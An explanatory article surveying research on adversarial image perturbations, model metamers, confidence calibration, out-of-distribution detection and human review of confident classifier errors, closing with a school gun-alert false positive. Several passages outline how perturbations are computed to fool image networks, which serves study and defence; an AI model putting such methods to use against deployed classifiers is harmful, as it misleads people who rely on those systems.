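Adversarial perturbations seem to be the clearest case of a difference between people and machines, because one that a person can hardly see changes a network's answer. Part of this difference may come from the limits of the eye and the screen, since some perturbations are too small to alter any pixel on an ordinary screen and a person can't respond to them.

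In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed perturbations that might also affect people. They computed each one to fool ten CNNs at once, and added a layer to the networks that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. The changes were visible, but a person with unlimited time would usually still name the original object.

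Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of masks, and chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of noise the same, but the perturbation no longer matched the photograph.

People made more mistakes with the matched perturbation than with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analysed the same data and found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect was far larger on two CNNs that were not used to design the perturbations. The matched versions fooled them 57% to 89% of the time, and the upside-down versions less than 2% of the time.

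People may have made the extra mistakes because the matched perturbations hid important parts of the object. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to a model, with "cat" and "dog" as the choices. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time. Damage to the aeroplane wouldn't favour dogs over cats, so the perturbation must have added something slightly doglike.

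Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph (of an omelette, for example) side by side, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the one that looked more like a cat. The 389 participants agreed with the networks about 6 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all sizes of change.

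When the images were changed by only 2 steps, people chose the version the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that hadn't been used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. Inattention probably explains a little of the difference, because distracted participants' choices drift towards 50%.

These experiments measured a faint preference between two nearly identical pictures. When people classified single images, they made relatively few errors even with the largest changes. The perturbations therefore aren't pure noise to human vision, but the results don't show that people make the same mistakes as networks. The effect is still far stronger in networks, strong enough to make one call a banana a crocodile.

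The network's design somewhat affected what people saw. In a direct comparison, they judged perturbations made with vision transformers to look like the target more often than those made with CNNs. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly related to the number of edges.

### Patterns that people don't perceive

A perturbation towards "cat" might contain a real property of cat photographs that networks detect and people mostly don't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples exist because networks use such properties, which they call non-robust features. These features predict the label well, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. A cat's overall shape is a robust feature, because a change too small to notice can't turn it into a dog's.

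Their main experiment trained a network on pictures that seem mislabelled. The procedure has three steps.

1. Take an ordinary training photograph, such as a dog, and compute a small perturbation that makes a trained network classify it as something else, such as a cat.
2. Give the altered photograph the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog, and do the same for the rest of the training set.
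3. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, the researchers chose the new label at random for each picture, so only the perturbation, and not something like a dog's shape, predicted it. The new network still classified ordinary photographs well. It should have learned nothing useful about real cats if the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network.

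In another version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". The new network could have learned that a dog's shape means "cat", which would have made it misclassify real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which reviews the experiment, explains that the network still learned from the non-robust features.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier finding that new networks can learn from 5% of an image's pixels, because here no trained network had altered the test photographs.

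Ilyas and colleagues also filtered the non-robust features out of a training set. A network trained normally on what remained was harder to fool with perturbations, but less accurate on natural images. So part of a standard network's accuracy comes from patterns that people don't use, and an attacker can change those patterns without changing the object.

The result partly explains why networks and people label these images differently, though it doesn't reduce the difference. When a network answers "cat" for an altered picture of a dog, it has found evidence that really does go with cats in its training photographs, and that someone has added to the picture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such features themselves if they could recognise them. Even if they would, "cat" would still be the wrong answer.

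Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes images that rely on these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular set of network weights without adding or removing any predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues used perturbed photographs, so their experiments don't establish how much non-robust features contribute to a model's confidence in fooling images or in natural photographs such as the stingray labelled "volcano".

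### Images that a network can't tell apart

All the experiments described so far start with a wrong label and look for something in the image that might lead a person to agree with it. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead starts with a correctly labelled photograph and looks for other images that the network treats as equivalent to it.

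In human vision, metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical. A yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are an example, because they produce the same response in the eye. A model metamer is the equivalent for a network. If $h(x)$ is the list of responses that a photograph $x$ produces at some stage of the network, a metamer is a different image $x'$ for which

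$$h(x') \approx h(x)$$

Feather and colleagues adjusted random noise by gradient descent until the network's responses to it at the chosen stage matched its responses to the photograph. They kept the resulting metamer only if this match was much closer than the match between two random photographs, and if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. Each stage of these networks receives input only from earlier stages, so responses that match at one stage also match at all later ones. If the network is 99% confident in its label for the photograph, it will be about as confident in its label for the metamer.

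About 20 people in each experiment saw the images briefly and assigned each to one of 16 categories. Metamers from the networks' early stages looked almost like the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. This happened with all ten networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets than the standard ImageNet one.

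The test conditions don't easily explain these results. People had to choose from a short list of labels, as Firestone recommends, but their answers for the late-stage images still showed no reliable pattern. Weak eyesight is also an unlikely explanation, because a metamer can differ from the photograph in ways anyone can see.

Texture bias doesn't explain why people struggle to recognise the metamers. Networks that rely more on shape, because they were trained on stylised pictures, had metamers that were just as hard to recognise. Training without labels didn't solve the problem, and networks that coped better with distorted images didn't have more recognisable metamers. Adversarial training made metamers considerably easier to recognise, but people still recognised the late-stage ones less well than natural images. Feather and colleagues found much the same with speech-recognition networks,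 whose late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

However, other networks mostly failed to recognise the metamers too. For example, the metamers that Feather and colleagues made from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50 were generally unrecognisable to other models. Across all the networks and stages, the metamers that were easiest for people to recognise were also the easiest for other networks. Much of the gap is therefore specific to the network used to make the metamers, rather than a general difference between machines and people.

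This fits Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target in an adversarial image if its noise is visible, it fools many systems, and those systems recognise ordinary objects as well as people do. But Dujmović and colleagues found that fooling many systems isn't enough. They chose 20 fooling images that at least nine of ten CNNs labelled the same way, and people given plausible competing labels picked the networks' label less often than chance. Several of those CNNs, including AlexNet, were well below human accuracy, so the conjecture doesn't strictly apply here.

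Each person may have their own metamers that look like noise to everyone else. Researchers can't search for these as they do in models, because the method requires a complete record of the responses at each stage, which nobody can obtain from a brain. Feather and colleagues doubt that a system that recognises objects must have metamers specific to it, since adversarial training and changes to a network's design greatly reduced them.

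## How much does a high confidence score tell you?

People can rarely tell from an image alone which wrong label a model will give it, so the model's confidence score is often their only warning of an error. The score is useful as a warning only if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's label, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{p}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means that

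$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

No finite test can check every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 90% to 100%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

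Here $n$ is the total number of answers and $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$. For example, suppose a model gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 98%, and 92% of them are right. It gives another 200 with an average confidence of 60%, and 57% of those are right. The gaps are 6 and 3 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.054.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will help identify mistakes. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. If a classifier is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence for every picture, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score. Conversely, a classifier with the same accuracy that gave 99% to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but a threshold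 between the two values would catch every mistake.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that within one family of networks, the more accurate ones seemed either better or worse calibrated depending on how many bins they used. A small difference in ECE is therefore weak evidence that one network is better calibrated than another.

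### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Researchers found in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated when choosing between two classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that this was no longer true of modern networks. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, an older network designed to read digits, had an expected calibration error of 4.85%, while a 110-layer ResNet had an error of 16.53%. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence exceeded LeNet's by an even larger margin.

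The likely cause is the quantity that training minimises, which for each picture is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This is about 0.01 when $p$ is 99% and about 0.001 when $p$ is 99.9%. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce this quantity by becoming more confident, and a large network has ample capacity to do so. Its accuracy on new pictures doesn't rise as much as its confidence. In one training run, the ResNet's error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those pictures got worse, as measured by $-\ln p$.

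Guo and colleagues proposed a simple repair called temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. In the earlier example, logits of 9, 4 and 2 for cat, dog and truck gave 99.2% for cat. With $T = 2$ the logits become 4.5, 2 and 1, and the confidence falls to 89.9%. The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the best probabilities on a set of labelled pictures kept out of training.

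This one number reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for the 110-layer ResNet, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. A more flexible method, which also mixes the logits of different labels, raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49% because it fitted thousands of adjustable numbers to the quirks of a small set of pictures.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant $T$. This never changes which label ranks first, so it corrects no mistakes. It also uses the same $T$ for every image, so if a network gives the same logits to a photograph of a cat and to a meaningless pattern, both will have the same confidence after scaling.

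### Does calibration survive unfamiliar images?

Ovadia and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. They compared several ways of making its confidence scores more accurate, including an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives the ECE across the 80 combinations of distortion and strength.

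| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less than on ordinary photographs. It corrects for the overconfidence found in the pictures used to choose $T$, and a network is usually more overconfident on distorted pictures. An ensemble can adjust its confidence for each picture, because networks that give the same answer for a clear photograph may give different answers for a strange one, and averaging those answers lowers the confidence. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Training a single network with twice as many filters didn't have the same effect.

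Minderer and colleagues found that two newer designs that don't use convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were more accurate and better calibrated than most earlier networks. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as distortions got stronger. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary photographs but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. CLIP, which wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

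More data doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When the team increased one ResNet's initial training set from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185. They suspect that model design matters more, though the model families they compared were also trained differently.

These results show that more accurate networks need not be more overconfident, but a modern network's high scores can still be unreliable on some inputs. In the 2025 repeat of the fooling-image experiments, the network most easily fooled by unstructured noise was a vision transformer, with a median confidence above 99%, even though it belongs to one of the best-calibrated families. Calibration tests use photographs, mostly of things on the label list, so a network can do well on them even if its scores for noise are meaningless.

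### Why a good average doesn't protect rare images

Suppose a classifier gives 800,000 answers at 99% confidence or more, and 99.5% of them are right. That is excellent calibration, and it leaves 4,000 errors. Now suppose that 4,000 of the 800,000 answers concern unusual images, such as vehicles lying on their sides, and that only 70% of those are right. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such case:

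$$4{,}000 \times (1 - 0.70) = 1{,}200$$

The unusual images account for 0.5% of the confident answers and 30% of the confident errors. On the other 796,000 images, the classifier makes 2,800 errors, a rate of about 0.35%. The classifier is therefore about 85 times as likely to be wrong on an unusual image as on one of the others, although its confidence is at least 99% on both.

The problem would barely raise the ECE. Even if a researcher put the unusual images in their own bin, with an average confidence of 99.5%, the 29.5-point gap between confidence and accuracy would add only 0.0015 to the total, because the bin contains so few images. In an ordinary test, they share a bin with the common images, and slightly better accuracy on those cancels out the gap.

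Finding the problem requires a separate test on many labelled examples of unusual images. With 400 of them, a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Since only one confident answer in 200 is about such an image, someone sampling at random would have to check about 80,000 confident answers to find 400. They would also have to know which kind of unusual image to look for.

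### Letting a model decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person or another system. Suppose a wrong answer costs $C_w$ and declining costs $C_d$. If the confidence $p$ is calibrated, the expected cost of answering is $(1-p)\,C_w$, so the model should answer when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_d}{C_w}$$

If a mistake is 50 times as bad as declining to answer, the model should answer only when its confidence is at least 98%. An overconfident model is right less often than its scores indicate, so it will make too many mistakes at that threshold.

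Someone who can check only a fixed share of the answers, say the least confident tenth, needs the wrong answers to come near the bottom when the answers are sorted by confidence, but doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Researchers measure this ordering with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A confidence score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

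By this measure, ordinary softmax confidence did well in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments. On CIFAR-10, their network was 80% confident on average when it was wrong, but it was usually more confident when it was right, and the AUROC was 93%.

Accuracy can also matter more than calibration for selective prediction. Minderer and colleagues compared two related networks, one with an error rate about 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the models declined to classify more than 70% of the pictures. The comparison assumes that all mistakes are equally serious, so it may not apply where a rare mistake is far more serious than the others.

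### Objects that aren't on the list

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to spot unfamiliar inputs so that the model can decline to label them. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated an image as unfamiliar if the model's confidence, measured by its largest softmax probability, was low. Their method is now the standard baseline.

The baseline can work even when a network is very confident about meaningless images. The digit reader that was 91% confident on average about random noise was even more confident about most real digits, so its scores separated the two with an AUROC of 90%. For a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of landscapes and other scenes, the AUROC was 95%. The digit reader's AUROC was lower for printed letters, at 85%, presumably because letters look more like digits than noise does.

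Later methods were designed to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input. In its best-known result, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, tuning ODIN requires examples of unfamiliar images, and in practice nobody knows in advance which ones a model will receive. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason.

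Energy scores use the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. In the simplest version, the score is

$$S(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. Logits of 9, 4 and 2 give a score of about 9, while logits of −1, −6 and −8, which have the same softmax confidence, give about −1.

A feature-distance detector measures how far a late layer's responses to an image are from its responses to the training images. An image can be closer to "cat" than to any other class and still be far from every cat image in the training data, in which case the detector rejects it.

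### ImageNet-O

Most early tests of OOD detection used images such as textures or noise, which differ from the training data in many ways at once. ImageNet-O is harder because its images come from the same larger collection as ImageNet's photographs, and only the objects are new. For example, ImageNet-O has pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, which is not an ImageNet class, although triceratops is.

Hendrycks and colleagues started with the larger collection, removed images from the usual 1,000 classes, and kept those that a ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. From these they picked 2,000 clear images by hand to form ImageNet-O. To score a detector, they mixed ImageNet-O with ordinary test photographs from 200 classes and ranked all the images from most to least suspicious. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of flagged images that are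 unfamiliar, averaged over all thresholds. Random ranking gives 16.7%, because about one image in six comes from ImageNet-O.

| Network | AUPR, softmax baseline |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 16.7% |
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152, a later CNN | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 24.8% |

The early networks' confidence was no better than chance at separating the new objects from the known ones. The filter exaggerates this because it kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. But the filter did not use AlexNet or DenseNet-121, and they scored just as poorly, which shows that CNNs of the period tended to be overconfident about the same unfamiliar objects.

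Using the largest logit instead of the largest probability didn't help. It changed DenseNet-121's score from 16.1% to 15.8%, and was slightly worse overall across more than ten models. A network that responds to a Tyrannosaurus as strongly as to a triceratops gives the Tyrannosaurus both a high probability and a high logit. I also doubt that energy scores would have helped much here. The energy score equals the largest logit minus $\ln \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the confidence, so at 99% confidence it differs from the largest logit by only 0.01.

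*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) still describes ImageNet-O as much more challenging than the four image collections that most papers used. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the softmax baseline was still hard to beat in general, five years after it was introduced.

ImageNet-O is a poor guide to current models. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the test becomes trivial for a network trained on the larger ImageNet collection, because the objects are no longer new to it. A model trained on billions of captioned web pictures has probably met most of them. For such models, the more common problem is that none of the available answers is right, either because the list of captions is incomplete or because the question presupposes something false. A multimodal model can sometimes report the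 problem when the prompt asks it to check the picture first.

Some inputs, such as model metamers, will get past any detector of these kinds. If a metamer produces nearly the same responses as a photograph at the layer a feature-distance detector uses, the detector must give both nearly the same score. The same is true of energy and softmax scores, which depend only on the network's final responses. To reject the metamer, a detector would need other information, such as responses from an earlier layer or a different network.

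### Confidence in words

Users of a multimodal model often have to ask it how confident it is. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these stated confidence scores match accuracy. The table shows some of the results on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images from many academic subjects, and on IsoBench, which presents the same problem either as an image or as text, such as a function shown as a graph or as an equation.

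| Model | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro | ECE, IsoBench images | ECE, IsoBench text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Most of the models were overconfident. GPT-4.1 was right only 65% of the time on MMMU-Pro, but its average stated confidence was about 97% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Nearly all the models were also worse calibrated on images than on the same problems in text, possibly in part because they made more mistakes on the images without lowering their stated confidence enough.

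OpenAI's o3 was the exception, with an ECE below 0.1 in most of the tests. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to its ability to work with the image while reasoning. That explanation is based on only two models, o3 and o4-mini, both from OpenAI. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, their ECEs were 0.242 and 0.388, so neither was well calibrated on every test. All the models in the study are well behind the best of late 2026, and the questions are hard for people too, so the figures don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do on easy images.

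Good calibration can also hide a weak link between a model's confidence and its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that a calibrated model can correct itself repeatedly in its written reasoning, reach a wrong answer and still state high confidence. It compared models' confidence with and without access to their own reasoning, and tested whether they gave higher confidence to correct reasoning than to flawed reasoning. In the models studied, the reasoning had surprisingly little effect on confidence, and training to improve calibration could make this worse.

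A model can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) by matching its confidence to its average accuracy on each type of question, so a low ECE doesn't show that the model is less confident when it is wrong. For example, a model that is right on 80% of chart questions and states 80% confidence on all of them is calibrated on charts, but it is just as confident about the charts it misreads as about the others.

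A single confidence score also combines two kinds of doubt, because a model may misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reason badly. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to state one confidence for what is in the image and another for the reasoning. They had no labels for which perceptions were correct, so they estimated visual certainty partly from how much the model's output changed when they altered the image. Calibration and accuracy both improved across 13 benchmarks.

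### Confident answers that don't depend on the picture

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used a similar signal to look for answers that make little use of the image. The method finds the region that a question is about, blurs it, and measures how far the model's probabilities for the next piece of a word move. If $p(t)$ is the probability of piece $t$ with the original picture and $q(t)$ its probability with the blurred one, the Visual Sensitivity Index is

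$$\text{VSI} = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with 99% confidence. The index is about 0.003 if blurring lowers that confidence to 98%, and about 0.46 if blurring lowers it to 60%. Zhang counts anything below 0.05 as insensitive.

In tests of six open models on three sets of questions about images, between 40% and 97% of the answers were insensitive, depending on the model and the question set. Many of these answers were still correct. The models also tended to give insensitive answers to the same questions, even when they had different image encoders, so a second model may be a weaker check on the first than hoped.

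On 11 questions, three of the models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B) all gave wrong answers with high confidence, and blurring the relevant region of the image hardly changed their probabilities. Zhang shows six of these questions, and on each one all three models were more than 99% confident in the wrong answer. The mistakes include answering that a clearly visible object is absent and misjudging the colours of shapes.

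These are confident errors in the strict sense, made by multimodal models on images that people find easy. The evidence that the models did not use the relevant part of the image is weaker. If a model has already answered that there is no spoon, there is no reason to expect blurring the spoon to change that answer. Blurring a coloured shape also leaves much of its colour intact.

Zhang argues that the blur was strong enough to matter, because simple classifiers trained on the image encoders' outputs could tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the same pictures. But an encoder's output can show that a region is blurry and still contain enough information to identify the object in it, in which case the answer shouldn't change. A better test would replace the region with something that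 makes a different answer correct.

The index was useful for detecting mistakes in some conditions but not in others. Zhang compared it with softmax confidence, stated confidence and combinations of these in 18 pairings of a model and a test. Plain softmax confidence was the best signal in 10 pairings, a combination that included the index was best in seven, and the index alone was best in one. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the index had an AUROC of 87% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, though this was based on only 46 questions. On mathematics questions, it had an AUROC of 29% for LLaVA-1.5, meaning the answers most sensitive to the image were more likely to be wrong.

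Zhang therefore recommends using the index alongside other signals and checking it for each model and task. It adds most where softmax confidence is a poor signal. It can't detect an error when the model uses the right part of the picture but misclassifies it, and it may give a false alarm when the rest of the picture is enough to justify the answer.

### When confidence ranks answers well

Results from Hendrycks and Gimpel and from Zhang show how much the value of softmax confidence varies.

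| Model | Test | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit reader | MNIST | 98% | 97% |
| CNN | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 93% |
| CNN | CIFAR-100 | 79% | 87% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | POPE (is a named object in the picture?) | 88% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 88% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | HallusionBench (charts and illusions) | 71% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MMVP (basic visual details) | 53% | 48% |

LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL-8B were equally accurate on POPE, but sorting their answers by confidence would have found most of LLaVA-NeXT's mistakes and hardly any of Qwen3-VL-8B's. The comparison is imperfect because Zhang had to leave out 28% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers, which were gibberish. Still, a model's accuracy doesn't show whether its confidence scores can be used to find its mistakes, and a good result for one model may not hold for another.

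Confidence scores work best for spotting mistakes when most mistakes are close calls between known classes, as with a blurry CIFAR-10 picture that might be a cat or a dog. The evidence supports both labels, so softmax divides the probability between them and the score falls. Confidence scores fail when something pushes the model strongly towards one wrong answer. This can happen when someone deliberately searches for an image that fools the model, when an unfamiliar object resembles a known one, or when the model has a strong learned bias about what a picture should contain. The score then stays high, and raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% may remove more right answers than wrong ones.

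## When should a person check a confident model?

A human reviewer is most likely to catch the errors that people wouldn't make, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the model will approve it.

Suppose a model and a person each misclassify 500 of 10,000 images, or 5%. If their errors are independent, the person also misclassifies 5% of the 500 images the model gets wrong, so both fail on 25 images, or 0.25% of the total. If the person instead misclassifies half of those 500, both fail on 250 images, or 2.5%. Error consistency, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0 in the first case and 0.47 in the second.

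The pair gets down to 25 errors only if it uses the right answer whenever either of them has it. With independent errors, the person is right and the model wrong on 475 images, and the model is right and the person wrong on another 475. If the person always overrules the model, the final error rate is 5%, the same as without the model. Someone has to settle the 950 disagreements, perhaps by taking a longer look or asking a second person. A reviewer who approves the label without really looking at the image passes on all 500 of the model's errors.

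### Combining a person's judgement with a network's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how well a person and a model can classify images together. They made 4,800 images by adding phase noise at four strengths to 1,200 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. Phase noise shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture out of alignment. They collected 28,997 labels from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each label as low, medium or high. Five CNNs labelled the same images after varying amounts of retraining on noisy pictures.

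In this experiment, people and networks judged images without reviewing each other's answers. A statistical model then combined their judgements two at a time, using labelled images to estimate how reliable each judge was and how strongly their scores were correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

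Pairs of one person and one network correctly classified 93.3% of the images with the weakest noise and 74.8% of those with the strongest. Those figures fell to 89.5% and 63.6% without both the confidence ratings and a correction for the mistakes each member of the pair habitually made on particular labels. The network's confidence improved accuracy more than either the person's confidence or the correction did.

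Steyvers and colleagues also derived the conditions under which a mixed pair does best. Let $a_H$ and $a_M$ be the average lead that the person and the machine give the right label over the wrong ones, $\sigma$ the spread of their scores, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The strength of the combined signal is

$$r_{HM} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a_H^2 + a_M^2 - 2\rho\, a_H a_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

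and a higher value always means higher accuracy. For two equally good judges it simplifies to $\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{2/(1+\rho)}$. With a correlation of 0.4 the pair's signal is 1.20 times as strong as one judge's, and with 0.7 it is only 1.08 times as strong. A person therefore gains more from a network than from a second person of the same ability.

The partners can't be too unequal, though. Steyvers and colleagues required a person paired with a network to beat both two people and two networks. With correlations of 0.4 and 0.7, the formula implies that the weaker partner's signal must be at least about 79% as strong as the stronger one's. AlexNet sometimes fell below that level, and a person paired with it didn't always do better than two people.

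Beating either partner alone is much easier, at least in theory, because an ideal combination never does worse than its better member. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that someone who used an AI's advice perfectly would never do worse for having it, although the advice would help less the more the AI's information overlapped with their own. When advice makes people perform worse, the cause must therefore be how they use it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that a gain is hard to guarantee without knowing exactly how the person's errors overlap with the AI's. This overlap is usually uncertain for rare kinds of image because there are few labelled examples from which to measure it.

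### What people do when they see the score

In practice, reviewers usually see the model's answer, often with its confidence. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested how seeing this confidence affects people's decisions. Seventy-two people used census details such as age and occupation, not images, to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own guess first, then chose whether to keep it or use the model's. Only some of them saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 9 times out of 10".

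In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often than those who didn't when that confidence was above 80%. Below 80%, seeing it made little difference. The model's confidence was well calibrated, so this was sensible, but it didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing the confidence would help more if people and the model made different mistakes.

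The switching figures cover both right and wrong model answers, and a person deciding whether to trust a score of 95% can't tell which kind it belongs to. This is worrying because, if the score makes people more willing to give up their own answer, it will also do so when the model is confidently wrong.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this more directly, using photographs, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw an image, the label a ResNet-34 gave it and the model's confidence, and said whether the label was right. Before each question, they read a short definition of the label and saw three example photographs. The table gives the ImageNet results for participants who got no other help.

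| ResNet-34's confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 92% | 43% |
| 40% to 60% | 89% | 59% |
| Below 30% | 76% | 79% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong labels that came with high confidence. On a second set of images, of dog breeds, they accepted about three-quarters of such labels.

This experiment can't show whether the confidence score made people miss the model's errors, because everyone saw the score and there was no comparison group. The pictures also differed, since many of the confident mistakes involved partly hidden objects or scenes that could reasonably have several labels. A person who accepts "desk" for a photograph officially labelled "monitor" hasn't been fooled. People therefore probably catch more than 43% of confident errors on clear pictures.

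Another result from the same experiment supports this. Participants judged photographs with computed perturbations small enough that the object should still have been easy to recognise. Averaged over the three levels of confidence, they rejected about 71% of the network's wrong labels on these photographs, compared with 61% on the unaltered ones. People seem to be better at catching mistakes they wouldn't make themselves.

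Explanations hardly helped participants reject confident errors. Some participants saw heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network's prediction, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label. Neither raised the rejection rate for confident errors above 45%. For low-confidence errors, the similar photographs raised the rate from 79% to 89%, since people can often see that the examples show a different kind of bird.

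### A gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn detained a group of teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. One of them, Taki Allen, had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which scans the school's camera footage for objects resembling firearms, had flagged Allen as possibly holding one. According to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%.

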